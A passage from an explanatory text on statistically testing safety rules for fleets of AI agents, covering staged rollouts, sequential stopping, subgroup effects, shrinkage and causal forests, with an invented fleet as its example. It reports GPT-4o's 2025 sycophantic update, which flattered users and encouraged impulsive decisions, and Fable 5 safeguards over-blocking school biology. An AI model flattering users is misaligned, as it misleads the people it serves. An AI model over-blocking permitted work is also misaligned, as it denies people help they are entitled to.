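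The solution is to compare the versions within each day and then average the results across days, weighting each day by its total traffic. Here the days count equally, so the new version's rate is 1.75% and the old version's is 1.51%. The same problem arises if an operator gives the new rule to half the customer service agents but only a twentieth of the security testers. Pooling the two groups would mix the effect of the rule with the difference between the kinds of work.

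An operator can also discard the early stages and use only the last, but this can leave out some kinds of users. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulated two million users of a sports website, where frequent visitors preferred a new feature and occasional visitors preferred the old page. Each user kept the version assigned on their first visit. Frequent visitors tended to arrive early, so the users assigned in the last stage were mostly occasional visitors. When the new version's share rose from 10% to 50% halfway through, pooling all the data led to the wrong choice, but weighting the stages correctly removed the bias.

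Some software automatically sends more users to whichever version seems to be winning. In the same simulation, this approach usually picked the wrong version too, and it produced fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 runs. It generalised too quickly from the early users to the later ones. An operator who wants to know how a rule affects different agents should keep each version's share of users fixed within each stage.

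### Stopping when one group is being hurt

If the new rule is doing damage, the operator will want to end the test early. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one makes a false alarm more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Sequential tests avoid this increase by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Some allow a few planned checks, as in medical trials, and others allow the operator to check at any time.

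Most of these tests use pooled data, so they can miss harm to a small group. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of the participants and had no effect on the rest. Even when the harm was one standard deviation of the outcome, the test stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time.

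The test stops if the difference between the two arms exceeds 2.37 standard errors. Halfway through, the harmed group contains about 100 people, and their results alone would show a difference of about 5 standard errors. The expected difference in the pooled data is about 1.6 standard errors, so the test would probably continue. In general, if the treatment affects only one group, pooling multiplies the expected difference, measured in standard errors, by the square root of that group's share of the sample. For a share of 10%, that factor is 0.32.

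Pooling is even more misleading if other groups benefit. After one day of an evenly split test in the invented fleet, the expected loss over all tasks is 0.6 standard errors, which is too small to notice. In security testing alone, the expected loss is more than 7 standard errors. These figures assume that tasks are independent, but the loss in security testing would still be obvious after a large correction for dependence.

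If the operator knows the groups in advance, the simplest solution is to run a separate sequential test on each. With four groups, running each test at a level of 1.25% limits the overall false alarm rate to 5%. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies this approach to users' reports of harm and finds that the stricter level delays an alarm only modestly. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026) instead combines the evidence from all groups to decide when an experiment has enough data. That makes sense for finding the best option for each group, but it could delay an alarm about a harmed group while data come in from the others.

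Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH for cases where nobody knows which group is at risk. At each check, it estimates how much the treatment harms participants with particular features, such as their age or type of device. Each estimate leaves out the participant's own result, so that someone who did badly by chance doesn't count as harmed for that reason. The method then gives each participant a weight,

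w = 1 − Φ[(h − d) / s]

where d is the estimated harm, s is its standard error, h is the smallest harm worth detecting, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into the share of the curve below it. The weight is roughly the probability that the treatment harms people like this participant by more than h. If h is 0.1, an estimated harm of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.98. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.05 gives 0.02. Finally, an ordinary sequential test runs on the weighted data, in which the unharmed participants now count for little.

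In simulations where the treatment harmed a group making up 12.5% of the 4,000 participants, CLASH stopped the experiment much more often than the pooled tests did. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test that was given the harmed group from the start. When the treatment was harmless, it caused no more false alarms than the pooled tests. But it performed poorly with only 200 participants, or with 500 features to choose from.

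Adam and colleagues also tried their method, CLASH, on a technology company's test of a software update with 500,000 users. The update made the experience much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three and better in two, with no clear effect in the other two. With a check after every 20,000 users, CLASH stopped at 40,000, as did a test on the worst region alone. The pooled test stopped at 60,000. It still caught the harm, probably because half the regions got worse, one of them much worse. A rule that hurts 5% of a fleet and helps most of the rest would be harder for the pooled test to catch.

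After an alarm, Adam and colleagues suggest ending the whole experiment if the harm is severe, ending it only in the affected group if the harm is milder, or continuing if the benefits are much greater than the harm. With a safety rule, the operator also has to consider that ending the test returns those agents to the old rule and its risks. If the test ends in only one group, that group will be underrepresented in the later data under the new rule, so the final average needs the same kind of reweighting as a staged rollout.

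### Wrong metrics and misleading averages

A harmful change can pass even a well-run test, either because the test measures the wrong thing or because it averages the results of people who are harmed with everyone else's. Two product updates illustrate these two failures, though neither was a safety rule. In each case, the company changed its product for many users at once after its tests had found no serious problem.

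*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test on a small number of users, which tracked ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were positive.

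The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Splitting its results by type of user would probably not have helped, because a group that received more flattery might also have given better ratings. A larger sample would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B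 tests look good.

User ratings are just as poor a guide to a safety rule, because people tend to dislike a block even when it prevents an accident, and they may be happy with an agent that skips a check. Activity counts can also mislead. Kohavi and Longbotham note that a worse search engine makes people search more because they don't find what they want. An approval gate could likewise increase messages per task, which might look like greater engagement.

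The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 involved both kinds of failure. Users reported over several weeks that the coding agent had got worse, and Anthropic traced the reports to three separate changes, including the limit on message length mentioned earlier.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left on the default setting |
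| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limit of 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in final answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All sessions |

The changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could hardly distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

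The bug is the best example of how an average can hide a problem. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, so that resuming would cost less. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

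Suppose that 5% of sessions had been idle for over an hour and that the bug lowered their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall success rate would have fallen by only one percentage point. Success rate would have been a fine metric, but it needed to be compared between idle sessions with and without the change. Similarly, a safety rule that applies only in unusual circumstances should be tested by comparing sessions in those circumstances with and without the rule, and the test has to run long enough for those circumstances to occur.

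The main failure with the length limit was in measurement. The limit applied to every session, but Anthropic's tests before the release did not include the one that later showed the 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error for that figure, and in a wide enough set of tests, some scores will fall by chance. But the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. Averaging could still have hidden the drop. If only one of 20 tests fell by 3%, the average would fall by about 0.15%.

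Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that could make the agent less capable, and it will restrict model-specific changes to the models they are meant for. A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad change reaches, but it wouldn't by itself have revealed the bug in idle sessions or the flattery in GPT-4o.

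## Estimating effects for groups chosen in advance

Comparing idle Claude Code sessions with and without the bug would have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to check idle sessions separately. Small groups also give noisy estimates, and when a test's results are split into many groups, a few will look harmed by chance alone. An operator who chooses the groups before the test can work out how much data each one needs.

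### Testing the difference between groups

In the standard analysis, the operator first estimates the effect in each group by subtracting the success rate under the old rule from the rate under the new one. The operator then estimates the difference between the effects in two groups, which statisticians call an *interaction*, and checks whether chance could explain it.

Suppose the operator of the invented fleet tries the approval gate on a tenth of one day's traffic, split evenly between the rules. The standard error of a group's effect is

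s = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates under the old and new rules and n is the number of tasks under each. The results might look like this:

| Group | Tasks under each rule | Successes, old rule | Successes, new rule | Measured effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 240 | 249 | +3 | 3.2 |
| Customer service | 125 | 100 | 95 | −4 | 5.2 |
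| Data analysis | 50 | 42 | 36 | −12 | 8.2 |
| Security testing | 25 | 20 | 13 | −28 | 12.8 |

An effect is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Only the loss in security testing is significant, but the table doesn't show that the gate harms security testing and not data analysis. The two effects differ by 16 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(12.8² + 8.2²), or about 15 points, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

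The gap between the effects for security testing and coding is better supported. It is 31 points with a standard error of 13, which gives a p-value of 0.02, the chance of a gap at least this large if the true effects were equal. A single test of whether all four groups have the same effect gives a p-value of 0.04.

Researchers often skip the second step. The statistics blog Data Colada suggests that many published interactions may have "worked" only because one effect was significant and the other wasn't. The reverse error is just as easy to make with a safety rule. The loss in data analysis isn't significant, but its 95% interval includes losses of up to 28 points.

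### How many tasks a group needs

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. For a success rate near 80%, the number of tasks needed under each rule to detect a difference d is about

n = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / d² = 2.56 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. If the group makes up 5% of the traffic, the whole test must be 20 times as large as the group's own sample.

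| Difference to detect | Tasks in the group, under each rule | Tasks in the whole test, under each rule, if the group is 5% of traffic | Time in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 28 | 570 | 3 hours |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 20,480 | 4 days |
| 0.5 points | 102,400 | 2,048,000 | 410 days |

The first row slightly understates the number of tasks needed in the group, which is about 36, because results vary more at a success rate of 50% than at 80%. All the figures assume independent tasks, so they would be higher if tasks were clustered by user or organisation.

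Detecting a difference between two groups usually takes far more data than detecting the average effect. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derived the number in the title as follows. Take N tasks, half under each rule, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 tasks each, so its standard error is

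√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

Now split the tasks into two equal groups. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four means of N/4 tasks each, and its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The standard error has doubled, and bringing it back down takes four times as many tasks. If the interaction is also only half as large as the average effect, the standard error has to halve again, which brings the total to 16 times as many tasks.

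A study with 80% power for the average effect then has only 10% power for the interaction. The few interactions that reach significance are misleading, because only overestimates are large enough to reach it. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value. An operator who runs a small test and finds a significant loss in one group should therefore expect the true loss to be smaller than the estimate, unless the true loss was large enough for the test to detect reliably.

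The factor of 16 depends on what "half as large" means. Gelman had in mind a treatment with an average effect of 0.6, where the effect is 0.45 for women and 0.75 for men, so the interaction is 0.3. If the effects were 0.3 and 0.9, the interaction would be as large as the average effect and the factor would be 4. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* sorts interactions into 12 types because the sample needed depends on whether the second group's effect is reversed, absent or weaker. In Data Colada's example of a weaker effect, if a study with 100 people can detect the original effect, showing that some condition reduces it by 70% requires 800 people.

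Harm concentrated in one group can take much less data to detect than the average effect. In the invented fleet, the true effect in security testing is 31 points worse than in the other groups combined, a difference about 60 times the average loss. Because security testing is such a small group, the standard error of this difference is 4.6 times that of the average effect, but detecting the difference still takes less than a hundredth of the data needed to detect the average effect. Smaller differences take longer to detect. It would take about a week to distinguish the 2-point gain in coding from the zero effect in customer service.

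### False findings from many groups

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin for people with suspected heart attacks. When its researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin seemed slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and substantially helpful for everyone else. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) uses this result as its example of a finding nobody should believe, since no biological model could explain it.

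Other false findings are harder to recognise. An early trial of aspirin for people who had suffered a minor stroke reported that it prevented further strokes in men but not in women. Schandelmaier and colleagues recount that many doctors withheld aspirin from such women for years before later studies did not find the difference.

If a rule has the same effect everywhere and the operator compares m independent groups with the average at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 19% for 4 groups, 64% for 20 and 79% for 30. In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) simulated 30 groups with no real effect in any of them and got three "significant" results.

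*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) found 117 claims of subgroup differences in the abstracts of 64 randomised medical trials. The trial's own data showed a statistically significant interaction for 46 of them. Of those 46, researchers had planned 13 in advance and adjusted one for the number of tests. Later studies had tried to confirm five of the 46, and all five attempts failed.

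Five is a small number, and a follow-up study can miss a real interaction because it has too little data. But the estimates that combined several trials also moved closer to zero, as we would expect if the original findings were mostly due to chance.

Cancer research has much the same problem. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 large trials that reported results for subgroups. The trials evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects, but only one trial corrected for the number of tests. Of the 55 trials that claimed a difference between subgroups, 29 reported no interaction test.

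Trials that missed their main goal tested two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it, perhaps because researchers were looking for a group that had benefited. One stomach cancer trial found no overall benefit from adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy but suggested a benefit for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial in such patients found no difference. An operator whose new rule has failed to reduce accidents overall will be similarly tempted to look for a group in which it worked.

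### Correcting for the number of groups

There are two kinds of correction for multiple tests. *Family-wise* methods limit the chance of getting any false alarms. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, as in the earlier example of testing four groups at 1.25% each. It is safe but misses many real effects. In the invented fleet's small test, the gap between coding and security testing had a p-value of 0.019. The four groups form six possible pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and the gap is not significant. No correction would have been needed if the operator had named that one comparison in advance because the silent run showed that the gate would stop 75% of security tests.

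The alternative is to limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the operator flags. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the false discovery rate that the operator will accept. It then flags the k groups with the smallest p-values.

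Suppose an operator tests ten groups with q at 5%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.041. The procedure compares them with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, and flags the first four groups. Bonferroni would flag only two, because its threshold is 0.005 for every group. With no correction, the operator would flag all five.

Xie and colleagues built this procedure into a tool at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which has users in more than 200 countries. To find countries where a change worked unusually well or badly, they first convert each user's outcome Y into

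Y* = Y × (T − p) / [p(1 − p)]

where T is 1 for users with the new version and 0 for the others, and p is the share of users with the new version. In an evenly split test, this doubles the outcome of everyone with the new version and multiplies everyone else's by −2. The mean of Y* in a country then estimates the effect there. They subtract the average effect, test each country's result against zero and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

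In one experiment with a new layout, the tool flagged English-speaking countries with below-average effects and other countries with above-average effects. The engineers then realised that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. Uncorrected tests flagged many more countries, which would have made this pattern harder to see. Xie and colleagues had set q at 20%, accepting that about one in five flagged countries might be a false alarm. That rate is reasonable for choosing places to investigate, but too lenient for choosing agents to exempt from a safety rule.

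The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways, but overlapping groups can break it. For instance, many coding tasks are also long, so an operator who tests "coding" and "long tasks" together is partly testing the same data twice. In Xie and colleagues' simulations with overlapping features, the procedure let through too many false alarms when the real effects were small. They controlled the rate with another method, knockoffs, which creates a fake copy of each feature. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. The method keeps only real features that predict the effect clearly better than their copies do.

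### Judging a claim about one group

A p-value can't tell an operator whether a claim makes sense or how long someone searched for it. ICEMAN is a checklist for both. Schandelmaier and colleagues collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, had a panel of experts select the important ones and tested the result on 17 users. The version for randomised trials has five questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
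- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did they test only a few features, or correct for the number?
- If the feature is a number, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

Each question has four possible answers, ranging from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" or similar. For the interaction test, a p-value above 0.05 gets the worst rating and a p-value of 0.005 or less gets the best. Testing three features or fewer counts in a claim's favour, and testing more than ten without a correction counts heavily against it. Two answers in the worst category usually limit the claim to low credibility at most. The four overall ratings correspond roughly to a less than 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and more than 75% probability that the difference is real. For claims with low or very low credibility, the manual recommends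 using the overall effect for every group.

The checklist applies only to features fixed before the treatment. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial in which intensive insulin treatment seemed to increase deaths among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and reduce deaths among those who stayed longer. But the treatment itself shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two treatment groups were not comparable.

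Two findings described earlier show how the checklist separates strong claims from weak ones. In the anonymous exam test, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked school biology more than school mathematics. In the GAP benchmark, the safety paragraph improved Grok's behaviour more in pharmaceuticals (56 points) than in finance (9 points).

| Question | Fable 5: biology and mathematics | Grok: pharmaceuticals and finance |
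|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | Yes, the classifiers were meant to catch biology | No obvious reason to expect it |
| Earlier evidence? | Anthropic's own description and many users' complaints | Little or none |
| Chance unlikely? | Yes, 15 blocks out of 15 against 0 out of 15 | Yes if all runs are independent, no if only the seven scenarios per field count |
| Few comparisons? | Yes, one feature | No, one of 90 pairs of fields across six models |
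| Cut-off points? | None | None |
| Credibility | High | Low at best |

An operator should therefore expect biologists to encounter the Fable 5 safeguards more often than mathematicians do. For Grok, however, the operator should use the average gain of 24 points for both pharmaceuticals and finance until someone repeats the comparison with new scenarios.

A subgroup claim can have a very small p-value and still fall short of a high credibility rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, treatment soon after an injury cut deaths from bleeding by about a third, while treatment after three hours seemed to raise them by 44%. The interaction's p-value was below 0.0001, and the effect worsened steadily with delay. Schandelmaier and colleagues still rated the claim only moderately credible, partly because there was little earlier evidence for it. When Sherry and colleagues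 applied the checklist to 101 claims from cancer trials, they rated the credibility of 94 as low or very low and none as high.

The checklist's thresholds are arbitrary, as its developers acknowledge, and the experts disagreed about the ones for p-values. Nobody has yet shown that highly rated claims hold up more often than others, because so few claims are retested. AI operators can check this more easily, since they can often rerun a test on new tasks within days.

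### Shrinkage

A correction for multiple tests decides which groups to flag, but it leaves the estimates as noisy as before. *Shrinkage* improves the estimates themselves by pulling each one towards the overall average, and pulling harder where there is less data. If m is the average effect and s is the standard error of a group's estimate, then

shrunken estimate = m + w × (estimate − m)

w = t² / (t² + s²)

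Here t is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. When s is small compared with t, w is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. When s is large, most of the distance between the estimate and the average is probably noise, and the formula removes most of that distance. The resulting estimate is the best one if the true effects are normally distributed around m and the errors are also normal.

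The table applies the formula to the invented fleet's small test, where the average effect was −1.8 points. The operator assumes t is 5 points, based on how much the effects of earlier rule changes varied.

| Group | True effect | Measured effect | Weight w | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2 | +3 | 0.71 | +1.6 |
| Customer service | 0 | −4 | 0.48 | −2.8 |
| Data analysis | −2 | −12 | 0.27 | −4.6 |
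| Security testing | −30 | −28 | 0.13 | −5.3 |

Shrinkage brings three of the four estimates closer to the truth. The biggest improvement is in data analysis, where chance had made a loss of 2 points look like a loss of 12. But shrinkage makes the nearly correct estimate for security testing badly wrong, so a loss of 28 points there now looks hardly worse than the loss in data analysis.

### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

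In practice, analysts usually estimate m, t and all the group effects together in a *hierarchical model*, also called a multilevel model. For a rule change, it could take this form:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a(g) + b(g) × R

where p is the chance of success, R is 1 under the new rule and 0 under the old one, a(g) is group g's starting level and b(g) is the rule's effect on it. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The model treats the effects b(g) as draws from a common distribution, and this produces the shrinkage. More levels can represent tasks within groups or repeated runs of each task, and a level for AI models can estimate how far effects spread from one model to another.

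Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed software for fitting such models to AI evaluations (*HiBayES*, 2025). They intended it partly for agent tests that are too expensive to repeat often, with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states beforehand how plausible different values are (the *prior*) and then uses the data to update those beliefs.

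One of their examples resembles estimating the effect of a rule change. They ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents with tools, and estimated how the effect of more reasoning effort varied with the model and the difficulty of the task. Most tasks either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. A standard statistical model with one success rate for all similar tasks predicts fewer of these extremes, so they used a version that gives each task its own rate. An operator who analyses repeated runs of the same tasks under two rules will often need the same adjustment.

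Recent comparisons favour these models, within limits. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested them against methods that ignore how the data is grouped. Those methods gave biased results and could suggest differences between AI models that weren't real. Changing the amount of data also shifted the hierarchical models' estimate of the effect of reasoning only a quarter as much as it shifted the estimate from the cluster bootstrap, a common method that resamples whole groups of results.

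NIST also tested models of this type in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. A well-specified model gave accuracy figures similar to those from simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but it relied on more assumptions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses only conventional methods in its own software but acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies.

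Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. This is partly right, because shrinkage pulls in the extreme estimates that cause false alarms, and the ICEMAN manual accepts it as one way to allow for many tests. But the protection depends on how well t is estimated. If the estimate is too large, the model shrinks too little and some groups still stand out by chance.

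Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is riskier. They treat two models as performing equally if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely within the wider one. But a small group's interval can be wide enough to contain almost any other. If security testing had shown a loss of 10 points in the small test, its interval would have run from about −35 to +15 and contained the whole interval for coding. Under their rule, the two effects would then have counted as equal only because there was too little data.

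### When shrinkage hides the group that is badly hurt

The security testing row in the table above illustrates an obvious objection to shrinkage. The formula changes the estimates for small groups most because they are the noisiest, but a safety rule often does the most harm in a small group. An operator who saw only the shrunken figures would leave the gate in place and lose 150 security tests a day.

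A simple safeguard is to report both the measured and the shrunken figures with their uncertainty. Security testing would appear as a measured loss of 28 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 53, next to a shrunken loss of about 5. A gap that wide means the answer still depends on assumptions. For example, the shrunken loss is 5 points if t is 5, 12 if t is 10 and 20 if t is 20. Four groups are far too few to determine which value of t is right.

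The best remedy is more data from the small group. If the measured loss were 30 points after a full day's test, with the same t of 5, the shrunken estimate would be a loss of 18 points. After ten days with the same measured loss, it would be 28. The operator can collect this data faster by oversampling security tests or replaying recorded ones.

Another reply is to change the assumed distribution of the effects. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the odds of an effect 30 points from the average are less than one in a hundred million, so the formula treats such a result as mostly error. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, still places most groups close to the average but makes rare extremes more likely. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the odds are about one in 500. After the full day's test, the model would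 then estimate a loss of about 28 points in security testing instead of 18, while still shrinking the estimates for ordinary groups toward the average.

Even with heavier tails, the estimated loss stays at about 5 points when there are only 25 security tests under each rule, because bad luck is still a more likely explanation for the result than a rare, very large loss.

With so little data, it helps to start from something better than the overall average. The simple forecast from the silent run, which assumed a loss of 20 points wherever the gate applies, put the loss in security testing at 15 points. Shrinking the measured loss towards that forecast, with the same weight, gives a loss of about 17 points. The estimates for the other three groups change by less than a point.

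Default priors should also be checked. In one of the HiBayES examples, the prior implies that the standard deviation between two kinds of task is almost certainly below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or 3 points at a success rate of 80%. The actual gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on coding (47%) and reasoning (84%) was far larger. About 8,000 answers were easily enough to outweigh the prior, but 25 security tests would not be. A fall from 80% to 50% is 1.4 on the same scale, so an operator who used that prior for the effects of a rule would have nearly ruled out such a fall before testing began. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the model before fitting it to any data. If a 30-point loss never appears in those simulations, the prior is too narrow for a rule that could severely impair a group of agents.

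## Searching for affected groups that no one chose in advance

The groups an operator chooses before a test may not include the one the rule change harms most. For example, a list of jobs has no row for coding tasks about biology, such as the request from Patro that Fable 5's classifier flagged.

Searching the data can reveal affected groups that no one chose in advance, but it can also pick out groups that did worse only by chance. Medical journals and the US drug regulator guard against this by requiring researchers to register their subgroups before a trial. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) object in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that looking only at registered groups throws away a lot of information. Statisticians have since developed several ways to search with less risk of mistaking chance for a real effect.

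These methods describe each task by a list of features, X, such as its subject, its length and the tools the agent may use. They then estimate the average effect among tasks with a particular set of features, x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

This is the group effect for a very narrow group. With many features, almost no two tasks have the same x, so the methods have to pool tasks that are similar in the ways that matter for the effect.

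### Finding an effect in pure noise

Suppose a rule has no effect, and agents complete 80% of their tasks with or without it. An operator who doesn't know this tests the rule on 2,000 tasks, half with the rule and half without it, and records 20 yes/no features of every task. The operator sets aside 1,000 tasks and searches the other 1,000 for the feature that best separates harmed tasks from helped ones. The table shows a typical result with invented counts. The selected feature is whether the request contains a date.

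| Tasks | Request | Successes, old rule | Successes, new rule | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | With a date | 206 of 250 | 192 of 250 | −5.6 |
| Searched | Without a date | 197 of 250 | 210 of 250 | +5.2 |
| Held out | With a date | 199 of 250 | 201 of 250 | +0.8 |
| Held out | Without a date | 202 of 250 | 200 of 250 | −0.8 |

In the searched tasks, the rule seems to hurt requests with a date and help the others. The two effects differ by 10.8 points (p = 0.03). But the standard error of such a gap is about 5 points, so the largest of 20 gaps would average about 11 points even if every true gap were zero.

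The operator did not use the held-out tasks to choose the feature, so the expected gap on those tasks is zero. The observed gap could still be 5 points in either direction by chance, but the operator is now testing one feature instead of 20, so an ordinary p-value is valid.

### Causal trees

A causal tree automates this search. It sorts tasks by a series of yes/no questions into final groups called leaves, and gives an effect for each leaf. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, build one as follows:

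1. Divide the tasks at random into a building half and an estimation half.
2. In the building half, try every feature and every cut-off. For each possible split, estimate the rule's effect on both sides and keep the split with the best score.
3. Repeat this within each side until the groups become too small or further splits stop helping.
4. Sort the tasks in the estimation half into the finished tree, and estimate the effect in each leaf from these tasks alone.

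Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, use a simple score. If a split puts a share *a* of the tasks on one side, and the estimated effects on the two sides are τ₁ and τ₂, then

score = a(1 − a)(τ₁ − τ₂)²

The score is high when the effects on the two sides differ a lot and neither side is tiny. Athey and Imbens also subtract a penalty for noise in the leaves.

A split's score is the variance in effects that it accounts for. With the true effects in the invented fleet, separating security testing from everything else scores 45.8 and separating coding scores 9.4, so the tree would split off security testing first. That split alone accounts for nearly all of the fleet's variance of 47.6.

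Athey and Imbens call step 4 "honest" estimation. They tested it in simulations with 2 to 20 features. When they used the same data to build the tree and estimate the effects, 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time. With separate data, the intervals contained it 89% to 90% of the time. However, the estimates were less accurate because each step had only half the data. Trees that used all the data for both steps had squared errors 7% to 24% smaller.

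Features that make a task harder can mislead the search even when they don't change the rule's effect. Suppose the search splits tasks by length. Each time it raises the cut-off, one more task joins the short group, and that task was run under only one of the two rules. If length strongly affects success, the estimated effect jumps with every step, and the search may choose a cut-off where the jump is due to chance. Athey and Imbens therefore move the cut-off in larger steps that always include tasks run under both rules. This precaution matters for agents because their success often depends heavily on task length.

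### Causal forests

A slightly different sample of tasks can produce a very different tree, so Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, average many trees. For each tree in their causal forest, they draw a random subset of the tasks, use half of it to choose the splits, and use the other half to estimate the effects. To predict the effect on a new task, they find the task's leaf in every tree and average the estimates. A task may help choose the splits in one tree and supply estimates in another.

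Wager and Athey proved that, with enough data, a forest's estimates are roughly normally distributed around the true effect, so researchers can calculate a confidence interval for each kind of task. The proof assumes that success rates change smoothly with the features and that every kind of task has a chance of getting either rule. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the proof also requires very few features, which rules out many practical uses.

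Separating the data inside each tree isn't always worthwhile. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without this separation on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Separation worked reasonably well when differences in the effect were small or hard to detect. When the differences were large, forests with it could need up to 27% more data to be as accurate as those without. An operator who mainly wants to rank tasks by likely harm could therefore skip the separation inside the trees, as long as the final check uses tasks that weren't used to build the forest.

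### Effect estimates from ordinary prediction models

Other methods can use almost any prediction model to estimate effects. The simplest, the T-learner, trains one model to predict success under the old rule and another to predict it under the new rule, then subtracts the first prediction from the second.

The two models make different mistakes, and subtracting one from the other makes those mistakes look like effects. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) gives an example in which the treatment does nothing. On one side of the data 90% of people get the treatment, and on the other side 10% do. Each model is inaccurate where it has little data, so their difference contains a complicated pattern of effects that don't exist.

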